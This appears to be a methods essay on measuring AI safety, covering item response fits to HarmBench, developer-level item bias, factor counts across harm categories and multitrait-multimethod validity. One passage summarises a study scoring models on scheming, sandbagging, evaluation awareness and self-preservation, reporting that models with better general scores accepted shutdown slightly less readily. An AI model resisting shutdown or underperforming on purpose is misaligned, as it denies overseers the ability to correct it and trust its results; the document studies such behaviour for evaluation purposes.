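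### What this means for content categories

Both confirmatory fits have a copyright factor containing the same 100 items. They differ only in how they divide the remaining items, which are split into two groups by request type or six by content category. Dividing by content adds four parameters for each model, or 324 in all, and lowers the log-loss by 0.003. Stewart and colleagues prefer the request types because that division scores better on AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters.

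A model's scores on standard, contextual and copyright requests therefore predict its individual answers almost as well as its scores in all seven content categories do. Most of the predictive power of the seven category scores may come from how a request is presented and whether it asks for memorised text, so separate scores for categories such as cybercrime and misinformation may not reflect separate weaknesses.

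The content categories may still measure somewhat different things, since their factors, apart from copyright, generally correlate at between 0.65 and 0.85. The good fit of the request types doesn't prove that the form of a request matters more than its subject, because two ways of sorting the same items can predict equally well if they overlap or both pick up part of the same pattern. The published comparison doesn't include a model with one factor for copyright and one for everything else, which would show how much the six content categories add. It also doesn't divide each content category into standard and contextual items, which would show whether form and subject have separate effects.

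A single scale may also be enough for some purposes. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a single scale to each of six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, and positions on the scale ranked models almost exactly as their raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. This supports using IRT to shorten a benchmark, but it is weak evidence that the items measure one thing. In the example of models A and B, one scale reproduces the totals perfectly but does not show that the models have opposite profiles. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that safety may not be a single trait.

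HarmBench may not be typical either. Zhang and colleagues found one dominant dimension in MultiJail and fitted a single scale to all 18 of its harm categories.

### Why the two-parameter result is suspicious

The log-loss of 0.470 for the two-parameter single scale needs checking, because the one-parameter version, which is the same model with all discriminations equal, had a lower log-loss of 0.330. The two-parameter model can do worse on hidden responses if it overfits the visible ones, but then it should do better on the visible ones.

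The published AIC values can be used to check whether the software found the best values. AIC is 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of estimated values and *L* is the likelihood of the visible responses. For the two-parameter fit, AIC is 25,806 and *k* is 877, so −2 ln *L* is 24,052. For the one-parameter fit, it is 16,200. Halving each figure and dividing by the roughly 25,790 visible responses gives log-losses of 0.47 and 0.31 per response. The two-parameter fit was much worse even on the data used to estimate it, which should not happen with the more flexible model if the software had found the best values.

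The exploratory fits have a similar problem. Three exploratory factors can reproduce any pattern that the three request types can, but their log-loss on the visible responses is higher, at 0.243 compared with 0.225. It would therefore be unwise to draw conclusions from the lack of further improvement when exploratory factors were added.

Stewart and colleagues estimated their fits with py-irt, which uses variational inference, a fast approximation. The program's assumptions about likely parameter values can explain a small loss of fit, but hardly one this large. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, found py-irt substantially less accurate than the alternatives in simulations and left it out of their tests on real benchmarks. They were presenting a competing method, but independent simulations also give reason for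 caution. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions. They found that the methods able to handle large benchmarks can give unreliable item parameters and rankings when the pool of models is small or unevenly distributed.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had the same problem when their four-parameter models fit the data worse than their three-parameter ones, and they attributed it to failed optimisation. In their larger pool, with 296 HarmBench items, the two-parameter model's AIC was 615 points better than the one-parameter model's. This makes it less likely that the HarmBench items caused the poor result in the audit.

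The case against one scale does not depend on the faulty fit. Stewart and colleagues use the three-parameter version, with a log-loss of 0.322, as their main comparison. In the one-parameter version, which leaves out discrimination, going from one scale to three request types lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. Without the copyright items, the single scale also seems to work normally, and two factors still fit better. The direction of the result is therefore fairly secure, but its size is less certain because the other single-scale fits may also have missed their best values.

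A simulation could settle much of this. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows a recommendation from Jiang and colleagues to generate artificial responses from the fitted model, refit the model to them, and check whether this recovers the original parameters. For HarmBench, a researcher would generate responses for 81 AI models from a single scale. If a three-factor model then predicted these responses much better than a one-factor model, the software would be producing dimensions that aren't in the data.

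### Items that behave differently for different developers

Stewart and colleagues also tested the single score by comparing models from different developers. If one tendency to refuse explains every answer, two models with the same level of that tendency should have the same chance of passing any given item, no matter who built them. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when such models' chances of passing it differ by developer.

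DIF is different from a gap in average scores. The closed models in the audit passed 77.6% of HarmBench items, and the open-weight models passed 50.7%. The scale accounted for this gap, because no item showed a clear difference between the two groups after the researchers matched models by their position on the scale.

The developer comparison had to be between OpenAI, with 21 models, and Anthropic, with 11, because no other developer met the researchers' minimum of eight models and had a suitable group. They divided the models into three bands by their estimated position and compared pass rates within each band. For each item, the Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

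α = Σₛ(AₛDₛ/Nₛ) / Σₛ(BₛCₛ/Nₛ).

In band *s*, Aₛ OpenAI models pass and Bₛ fail, Cₛ Anthropic models pass and Dₛ fail, and Nₛ is the total number of models. If six OpenAI models pass and one fails, while two Anthropic models pass and two fail, the ratio for that band is (6 × 2)/(1 × 2), or 6. A ratio of 1 means that the two companies' models have equal odds of passing. The groups are small, averaging seven OpenAI models and fewer than four Anthropic models per band.

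To decide which ratios were too extreme to be due to chance, the researchers simulated 5,000 response matrices in which a model's developer made no difference. They flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded a cutoff that the most extreme item passed in 5% of the simulations. With all 398 items on one scale, they flagged 13. When they matched models separately within standard, contextual and copyright requests, only one item, a contextual one, remained flagged. A second method, which used each model's exact position instead of bands, flagged 17 items on the single scale and two with separate matching.

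Models A and B show how a mixed score can produce such flags. Suppose one developer's models are all like A and another's are all like B. Their total scores are equal, so matching on a single scale treats them as comparable. But the first developer's models have 7.4 times the second's odds of passing each refusal item, and the reverse is true for the copyright items. All 20 items therefore show DIF, even though each depends only on its own scale and works the same way for both developers. Matching on the separate scales removes the DIF.

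Evidence from school exams supports this interpretation. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) examined 42,180 English and mathematics items and found that many of the words linked to DIF belonged to minor topics the test designers had deliberately included. The groups of students differed on parts of the intended content that had been combined into a single total score.

Weaker differences between the developers remain even though matching within request types reduced the number of flagged items from 13 to one. Those counts use a strict cutoff that guards against even one false alarm across many items. With a separate 5% cutoff for each of the 398 items, the single scale produced 94 flags and matching within request types produced 50, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

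Narrower matching can also hide real differences. Suppose Anthropic trained its models especially well against contextual requests. They would score higher on contextual items, so the researchers would match them with OpenAI models that scored equally high, and the advantage would disappear. In the extreme case, matching models on a single item would remove every difference on that item. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't conclude that the developers are alike.

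Both explanations count against using a single score. Even if Anthropic's models really are better at contextual requests and no better at the others, a combined score mixes behaviours that can differ between models. Which explanation is correct matters more to someone using DIF to explain a particular failure. Shared training within each company may also have inflated the original count of 13 flags.

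A random control would help show whether grouping the items by request type caused the drop in flags. Researchers could divide the 398 items at random into groups of 199, 99 and 100, match models within each group and count the flags again. If the number fell as much, the shorter scales would be responsible, perhaps because they place models less precisely.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) used random controls of this kind on five tests of ability. They allowed for up to 128 dimensions, then looked for items that still favoured particular model families. They split the models by owner, chose the items with the least DIF using one half, and scored the other half on those items, so that items were not tested on the models used to select them. On four of the five tests, between 31% and 47% of near-tied pairs from different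 families changed order, compared with 11% to 25% for random sets of the same length. Extra dimensions therefore do not always account for the differences between model families, so HarmBench's much smaller pool may partly explain why its flags nearly disappeared.

### The judges behind the passes and fails

HELM used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B to grade each response on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top grade. This grading could create part of the separation between the two types of request if the judges were stricter about long answers to contextual requests than about short refusals, and some models tended to write longer answers.

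Because the same judges scored every response, HarmBench's separate text-matching scorer cannot be the source of the copyright factor, but the judges may still apply their scale differently to song lyrics and bomb instructions. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with the original scorers, and they limit their conclusions to HELM's version of the test. Rescoring the same responses with HarmBench's classifier for non-copyright items would show whether standard and contextual requests still separate.

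## Counting the dimensions behind many categories

The HarmBench audit tested how many scales are needed for the items in one benchmark. Factor analysis can do the same for a whole taxonomy by estimating how few dimensions would reproduce the correlations among scores on its harm categories. If one dimension is enough for 18 categories, a reader who knows a model's overall score can predict most of the 18 category scores. Three groups have run this kind of analysis on safety scores. Two reported one dominant factor, and the third reported three factors. The results differ partly because the groups used different rules to decide how many factors to count.

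### From correlations to eigenvalues

Factor analysis usually begins with one score per model in each category. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, averages each behavioural feature over all of a model's runs and rescales it to mean 0 and variance 1 across models. Correlating every pair of categories across models then gives the correlation matrix.

Suppose four categories have these correlations across a very large pool of models:

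| | Fraud | Theft | Hate | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Theft | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Harassment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The next step is to find the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most between models. The squared weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. Here, the variance is largest when each category has a weight of 0.5. It is then a quarter of the total of all 16 entries, or 12/4 = 3.0, which is the first eigenvalue.

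Among sums uncorrelated with that one, the contrast with weights of 0.5 for fraud and theft and −0.5 for hate and harassment has the largest variance, 0.6, which is the second eigenvalue. The differences within each pair give the last two eigenvalues, 0.2 each. The four eigenvalues add up to 4, the total variance of four standardised scores, so the first accounts for 75% of it.

### Deciding how many factors to keep

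A common rule of thumb treats a test as one-dimensional if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second. *Analyzing the psychometric properties of the PHQ-9 using item response theory*, a study of a depression questionnaire, uses this rule. In the four-category example, the ratio is 3.0/0.6, or 5, so by this rule the categories count as one dimension.

However, two factors generate these correlations. Fraud and theft load on one factor and hate and harassment load on the other, all at 0.894, and the factors correlate at 0.75. Two categories on the same factor then correlate at 0.894², or 0.8, and two on different factors correlate at 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6.

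The rule fails because the ratio depends on how closely the factors are related as well as how many there are. With these loadings, any two factors that correlate above 0.56 pass. For two equal groups of many categories, the ratio is roughly (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), where φ is the correlation between the factors.

The popular Kaiser–Guttman rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. It also gives too few factors here, only one, though it usually gives too many. *Exploratory graph analysis* (Golino and Epskamp, 2017) cites simulations in which the rule overestimated the number of factors in about 90% of 10,000 datasets.

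Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those of random data. Even unrelated columns correlate a little by chance, so their largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. Researchers generate hundreds of random datasets with the same numbers of rows and columns as the real data. They usually keep a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues at the same rank.

The method has two versions, which give different results for the example. The component version uses the correlation matrix unchanged. The second eigenvalue is 0.6, below the value of about 1 that random data give, so this version keeps one factor however many models are in the pool. The factor version replaces each 1 on the diagonal with the share of that category's variance that the factors explain, here 0.8. The eigenvalues become 2.8, 0.4, 0 and 0. In a large pool, random data give values near zero,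 so 0.4 exceeds them and this version keeps two factors.

*Searching for G*, a study of a reasoning test, notes the same weakness in the component version of parallel analysis, which tends to keep only one component when factors are highly correlated. Golino and Epskamp add that parallel analysis finds too few factors when samples are small or each factor has few indicators, and that it works well with about 500 cases or more. The three safety analyses all use far fewer language models than that.

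### Loadings, rotation and fit

A loading describes how strongly a category's score depends on a factor. Once researchers have chosen the number of factors, they can rotate the solution, which changes the loadings without changing the correlations it predicts. These three solutions all reproduce the example exactly:

| | Unrotated | Orthogonal rotation | Oblique rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, theft | 0.84 and 0.32 | 0.82 and 0.37 | 0.89 and 0 |
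| Hate, harassment | 0.84 and −0.32 | 0.37 and 0.82 | 0 and 0.89 |
| Correlation between factors | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The unrotated solution has a general factor, on which every category loads equally, and a smaller factor that contrasts the pairs. The oblique solution has two correlated factors and no general one. We can't tell from the scores alone which description is right, so a researcher who reports a general factor and one who reports two correlated factors may be describing the same result.

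Fit indices measure how far a solution's predicted correlations are from the observed ones. A single factor predicts a correlation of 0.67 for every pair in the example, which is 0.13 too low within pairs and 0.07 too high across them. Two common indices turn such errors into one number:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df(N − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here χ² measures the misfit, N is the number of models, and df is the number of correlations minus the number of loadings estimated. χ²₀ and df₀ are the values for a baseline in which no categories correlate. By convention, a good fit has an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95. The single factor passes the ratio rule but fits poorly on both indices, with an RMSEA of about 0.47 and a CFI of about 0.84.

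This conflict also occurs in real tests. *The Sussex Oxford Compassion for the Self Scale validity* examined a self-compassion questionnaire with five domains. A single factor fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.853, but the first eigenvalue was more than three times the second. The researchers accepted the questionnaire as "good enough" because of that ratio.

### Evidence for one dominant dimension

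Zhang and colleagues used the ratio rule to decide whether a single safety scale could cover all 18 harm categories in MultiJail. Their 61 configurations gave a ratio of 7.37. They repeated the analysis on XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful prompts, with 53 configurations and 3,080 prompts in 14 categories. The ratio fell to 3.31, which they call borderline.

By the approximate formula for two equal groups, factors that correlate at 0.76 could produce a ratio of 7.37, and factors that correlate at 0.54 could produce a ratio of 3.31. The MultiJail result is therefore evidence against unrelated dimensions, but not against closely related ones. Most of the content factors that Stewart and colleagues estimated for HarmBench correlate about that strongly. Six factors that all correlate at 0.75 have a first eigenvalue of 4.75 and five others of 0.25, a ratio of 19.

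Noise may explain part of the drop, because Zhang and colleagues ran XSafety only once and single responses can obscure a dominant factor.

Zhang and colleagues also report a Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin (KMO) score of 0.942 for MultiJail and 0.897 for XSafety. KMO measures whether the columns share enough variance to make factor analysis worthwhile, and a high score is compatible with any number of factors. The calculation normally requires inverting the correlation matrix, which is impossible when there are more columns than rows. Their matrix has far more prompts (columns) than configurations (rows), and they do not explain how they handled this. The correlations they report between category scores are easier to interpret, and are high and positive.

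A more direct check is Yen's Q₃, the correlation between two prompts' residuals, which are the differences between the observed results and those the single scale predicts. If fraud were a separate dimension, a model that did unexpectedly badly on one fraud prompt would tend to do unexpectedly badly on others. The average Q₃ was 0.027 for pairs of prompts in the same category and 0.004 for pairs in different categories. Both are far below 0.2, the usual threshold for a problem.

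Small residual correlations can still add up over a category. MultiJail has about 17 prompts per category in each language. If their residuals correlate at 0.023, which is the excess correlation within categories, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the category average a reliability of (17 × 0.023)/(1 + 16 × 0.023), or 0.29. Nearly a third of the variance in a category's average residual could then be specific to that category. The Q₃ result therefore makes large separate dimensions unlikely, but small ones could remain.

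The ranking of categories by difficulty also differs between configurations. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.465. Almost all configurations did best on requests for personal information, but the rank of bullying and harassment varied widely. Some of this variation must be noise, since most configurations failed on only a few percent of prompts.

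In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) found a dominant factor in a much broader set of behaviours. They wrote or generated 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming. Many scenarios put a model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user wants help with a pitch deck for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites stronger credentials each time the model objects. A judge model scored 24 models from nine companies on each scenario, using a scale of 1 to 5.

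Petrova and Burden averaged the scores for each behaviour and applied principal component analysis. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold. The same pattern led Charles Spearman to propose a general factor of intelligence, and Petrova and Burden compare their result to his.

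The six categories do little to predict which behaviours correlate most strongly in these data. Four of the five highest correlations are between behaviours in different categories. For example, deception, in the honesty category, correlates at 0.936 with boundary erosion, in the non-manipulation category.

The indicators that Petrova and Burden present as converging on one factor largely repeat one another. With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of 0.54, the first eigenvalue must be at least 1 + 36 × 0.54, or 20.4, which is 55% of the variance. The same two numbers determine Cronbach's alpha, which Petrova and Burden report as 0.978. Alpha is also a poor test of dimensionality, since two uncorrelated groups of behaviours, with correlations of 0.54 inside each group, would give an alpha of 0.93.

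Petrova and Burden's parallel analysis is separate evidence, but it used the principal-component version. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, above the random threshold of 5.34. The eigenvalues sum to 37, so less than 15 remained for all the others, and the second was only about 2.9. With 24 models and 37 behaviours, a second factor would have to be very large to exceed its random threshold. They acknowledge that the sample is too small for standard adequacy tests and that the structure may not be stable.

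### The behaviours that don't fit

Self-preservation was the only behaviour that loaded negatively on the general factor, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden suggest that it may be unrelated or even opposed to general alignment. With 24 models, a 95% confidence interval for a correlation of that size runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the data support "unrelated" better than "opposed".

Petrova and Burden's scoring rubric gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping its kill switch, so the negative loading means that models with better general scores did slightly worse at accepting shutdown. They write the opposite, that models high on the general factor show less self-preserving behaviour.

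Other low loadings may reflect easy scenarios. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) loads at 0.232 and evaluation awareness at 0.365, but the average score on each was 4.83 out of 5. These loadings are therefore weak evidence that the behaviours are separable in scores.

The general factor also correlated with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of performance on capability benchmarks, at 0.72 across 19 of the models. Petrova and Burden conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance. With so few models, the interval around the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so capability could explain between 16% and 78% of the variance.

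### Evidence for more than one dimension

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed whole benchmarks instead of harm categories. They fitted a separate IRT scale to each of eight benchmarks, which gave each of 134 models a score on each one, and then ran a factor analysis on the scores. They used an oblique rotation, which allowed the factors to correlate.

| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
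|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 |
| Two | 69% | CFI 0.88 |
| Three | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

The factor version of parallel analysis kept three factors and the component version kept two. RMSEA never reached the level of a close fit, but it can wrongly indicate a poor fit when a model has few degrees of freedom, and with eight benchmarks the three-factor solution has only seven. *Going beyond Mindfulness* omits RMSEA for that reason. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard at least two dimensions as the secure conclusion and use the three-factor solution to describe the finer structure.

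The largest factor is called refusal strictness. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively, at between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Over-refusal is the opposite end of this factor, not an extra dimension, but including it changes what the factor appears to measure, because a researcher who tested only harmful requests could not tell a model with good judgement from one that declines anything suspicious.

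The refusal strictness factor correlates with the contextual harm factor at 0.65 but is almost unrelated to the truthfulness factor, with a correlation of 0.01. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) belongs to the refusal strictness group and TruthfulQA to the truthfulness group, yet the two benchmarks correlate at −0.56. Because their factors are nearly unrelated, a correlation this strong means that at least one of the benchmarks also depends on another factor.

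Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked the result by fitting multidimensional IRT directly to 5,055 items. They estimated the item parameters on four fifths of the models and predicted every response of the remaining fifth, holding out each fifth in turn. This is a harder test than hiding single responses, although related models could still fall on both sides of the split. Converted to log-loss per response, the results are 0.416 with one dimension, 0.394 with two, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four. The second dimension improves the predictions most, the third about half as much, and the fourth only a little. The two-dimensional model has the best BIC.

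A parallel analysis of the items allowed up to 22 components. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat that figure only as an upper bound, because the method overcounts when items far outnumber models.

### Three factors and three kinds of scorer

The scoring methods suggest another explanation for the three factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list what each benchmark tests and how they scored it, and the factors line up more closely with the scorers than with the content:

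| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Harm refusal | Judge model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Harm refusal | Judge model |
| Refusal strictness | OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Judge model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | BLEURT-20, a trained similarity measure |
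| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Harm refusal | String match |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String match |

Both benchmarks on the contextual harm factor use string matching, and no other benchmark does. String matching typically looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a model that declines in other words could lose points on both benchmarks. This would make them correlate even if they had nothing else in common. AdvBench, one of the two, tests harm refusal, so by content it belongs with HarmBench. Do-Not-Answer also tests harm refusal, but it falls on the same factor as TruthfulQA.

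This is an inference from the published list, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not test it. It could be a coincidence, since a random division of eight benchmarks into groups of four, two and two would make the two string-matched ones a pair one time in 14. The match for the truthfulness factor is looser, because a classifier and a similarity measure work differently. Rescoring AdvBench and Health-ORSC with a judge model and repeating the analysis would show whether the third factor still appears.

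Two of the three factors also rest on only two benchmarks each. Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, recommend at least three items for each subscale of a questionnaire. With two, a researcher can't easily separate the factor's effect from something peculiar to that pair. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries of the loadings, not validated constructs.

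### Why the counts differ

The three analyses differ in almost every design choice:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Petrova and Burden | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Harmful requests | 37 behaviours, including honesty and manipulation | Harmful requests, over-refusal, truthfulness |
| Unit | Single prompts | Average per behaviour | One position per benchmark |
| Pool | 61 configurations of 16 models | 24 models | 134 models |
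| Scorer | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Each benchmark's own |
| Main stopping rule | Eigenvalue ratio | Component version of parallel analysis | CFI and factor version of parallel analysis |
| Result | One dominant factor | One general factor | Three factors, at least two |

Both analyses that found one factor used stopping rules that tend to miss correlated factors. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, changing the rule also changed the count from three factors to two.

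The content of the benchmarks also affects how many dimensions appear. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.57 among their five harmful-request benchmarks. If only those five were analyzed, the first component would capture at least (1 + 4 × 0.57)/5, or 66%, of the variance. That is more than the general factor captures in Petrova and Burden's data, so a researcher who left out over-refusal and truthfulness could easily report one dominant dimension.

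Petrova and Burden included honesty, and it loaded at 0.873 on their general factor, so content can't be the whole explanation. Their honesty scenarios test whether a model stays truthful under pressure, whereas TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common falsehoods, so the two may measure different constructs. Their 37 behaviours don't include over-refusal, so their results don't show how much general caution contributes to the factor.

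The unit of analysis affects how strong a dominant factor looks. Averaging about 24 scenarios per behaviour raises the correlations but hides any differences among those scenarios, which analysing single prompts preserves. The 60.2% from behaviour averages and the 47% from benchmark positions are therefore not directly comparable. Principal components also include variance that factor analysis excludes.

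In a small pool, a few unusual models can create a general factor. Zhang and colleagues' pool includes eight configurations of two Grok models that ran without extended reasoning. The worst of these gave unsafe responses 28.1% of the time, compared with at most 4.4% for any Claude configuration. If those eight scored four standard deviations below the rest in every category, and the categories were otherwise unrelated, every pair of categories would still correlate at about 0.65 by the formula for mixed pools. Repeating the factor analysis without Grok would show how much of the dominant factor depends on it.

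Repeated configurations of the same model raise a related problem, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows how to check for it. The researchers first analysed repeated runs as separate rows, then averaged each model's 15 runs and refitted the five factors to the resulting 25 rows. The two sets of factors were nearly identical, and 218 of 240 items stayed on the same factor. Zhang and colleagues could run the same check on their 16 base models, though averaging would not make up for having so few models.

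The choice of scorers may lower or raise the number of factors found. A single judge's leniency towards certain models can look like a general factor, while the errors of separate scorers can add factors. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that their factor could come from developers training for many kinds of good behaviour at once, a possibility that no stopping rule can exclude.

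## Comparing the same category across benchmarks

Scores for different harm categories on one benchmark may correlate because models behave similarly across the categories or because the same benchmark measured them all. Factor analysis of those scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but a researcher with scores from two benchmarks can test them. If the categories measure different things, a model's fraud score on one benchmark should predict its fraud score on the other better than it predicts its hate score on the other.

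### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this comparison into a general test in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treated every score as the joint result of a trait (the attribute of interest) and the method used to measure it. To build the matrix, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and correlates every score with every other. Here, the harm categories are the traits and the safety benchmarks are the methods.

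In one of their examples, a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test of the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated with courtesy on the word test at only 0.13. Correcting for the word test's unreliability raises that figure only to about 0.27. Someone who had seen only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest, when much of the correlation probably came from the rating method.

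Here is an invented matrix for fraud and hate scores on two benchmarks, A and B:

| | Fraud, A | Hate, A | Fraud, B | Hate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, A | 1 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Hate, A | 0.66 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Fraud, B | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Hate, B | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1 |

The correlations for the same category on different benchmarks, 0.72 for fraud and 0.50 for hate, are the evidence of convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske compare them with the other correlations to judge discriminant validity, using two main criteria:

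- The same-category correlation should be higher than the correlations between different categories on different benchmarks. Fraud passes, because 0.72 is above 0.56 and 0.52. Hate fails, because 0.50 is below both.
- It should also be higher than the correlations between different categories on the same benchmark. Fraud passes again, against 0.66 and 0.62, and hate fails again.

The second criterion is stricter because two scores from one benchmark usually share a scorer and a style of prompt, which can raise their correlation. Campbell and Fiske thought the first criterion was almost too obvious to state, although many published tests failed it. They expected most tests to fail the second. Desai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to 56 benchmarks of many kinds.

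A pass applies only to the categories in the matrix. Evidence that fraud differs from hate is not evidence that it differs from theft. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend including some traits that should be unrelated. Truthfulness would be a reasonable choice for a safety matrix, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found it almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Campbell and Fiske also recommend using methods that are as different as possible, which is difficult when so many benchmarks use the same few judge models.

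Much published work contains only part of the matrix. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 12 models on four benchmarks covering three kinds of risk. The benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed no more than random rankings would, with a Kendall's W of 0.10, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.20. The researchers consider this consistent with safety having independent dimensions. However, with so few benchmarks for each kind of risk, the disagreement could just as well come from differences between the benchmarks. Distinguishing these explanations would require several measures of each risk.

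### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) condenses the comparison of two categories into one number. "Heterotrait" means between different traits and "monotrait" within the same one. For fraud and hate, it is

HTMT = r̄(fraud, hate) / √(r̄(fraud, fraud) × r̄(hate, hate)),

where r̄ is the average correlation between separate measures. In the invented matrix, fraud and hate scores from different benchmarks correlate at 0.56 and 0.52, an average of 0.54. The same-category correlations are 0.72 and 0.50, and the square root of their product is 0.60. The ratio is 0.54/0.60, or 0.90. The usual cut-offs are 0.85 and 0.90, so fraud and hate exceed the first and are level with the second.

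*An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) proved that the ratio is a version of the correction for attenuation. It therefore estimates how strongly the underlying constructs correlate, and a value of 0.90 means they share 81% of their variance. Researchers normally calculate it from single items within one test. For harm benchmarks, it is better to use scores from different benchmarks, as here, because a shared scorer would raise all the correlations and push the ratio towards 1.

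The ratio corrects for the disagreement between the two hate scores as if it were noise. If the hate scores had agreed as well as the fraud scores, at 0.72, the ratio would have been 0.54/0.72, or 0.75, below both cut-offs. But the benchmarks may disagree because they define hate differently, in which case there is no single hate construct for the ratio to describe. A researcher should therefore check the agreement between the hate scores, here 0.50, before interpreting the ratio of 0.90.

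Rönkkö and Cho instead recommend estimating the correlation between constructs with confirmatory factor analysis and checking the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval. An upper limit below 0.8 gives no evidence of a problem. They call a limit between 0.8 and 0.9 a marginal problem, one between 0.9 and 1 moderate, and one of 1 or more severe. They present these cutoffs as guidelines that researchers can adjust, since theory sometimes predicts a very high correlation between two distinct constructs.

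Other methodologists reject fixed cut-offs below 1. In *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025) found proposed cut-offs from 0.70 to 0.95. They point out that the simulations supporting 0.85 assumed in advance which correlations were acceptable. They suggest deriving the limit from the data, because a construct should share more variance with its own measure than with another construct. For example, if fraud scores have a reliability of 0.80, their corrected correlation with hate should be below √0.80, or about 0.89.

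All these rules are hard to apply to a small pool of models. With 13 independent models, even an ordinary correlation would have to be below about 0.45 for the upper limit of its interval to fall below 0.8. Few pairs of harmful-request categories are likely to correlate that weakly.

When two constructs fail to separate, Rönkkö and Cho suggest checking first whether their definitions overlap and then whether the measurement model is wrong, before collecting different data. They give the example of a researcher who samples only blonde men and dark-haired women and so can't separate the effects of hair colour and gender. A pool of models whose developers all trained against fraud and hate together has the same limitation.

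### Five prompt sets and five scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell) applies the multitrait-multimethod matrix to five safety benchmarks: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their harm categories from the policies of major AI providers, which is a reason to expect them to agree.

The researchers split each benchmark into a set of prompts and a scorer, then applied every scorer to every prompt set, which gave 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer, so differences between scorers on one prompt set can't come from randomness in the answers.

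They tested 13 open models. Four were standard chat models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. Three were "abliterated" models, which other developers had altered to remove their tendency to refuse. The other six were popular fine-tuned models, including some for finance and medicine.

The scorers differ a great deal in what they count as unsafe. The last column gives the approximate share of answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts that each one marked unsafe:

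| Scorer | Judge model | What counts as unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | 12% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | At least 4 out of 5 for help that violates policy | 29% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific, convincing answer instead of a refusal | 45% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer | 97% |

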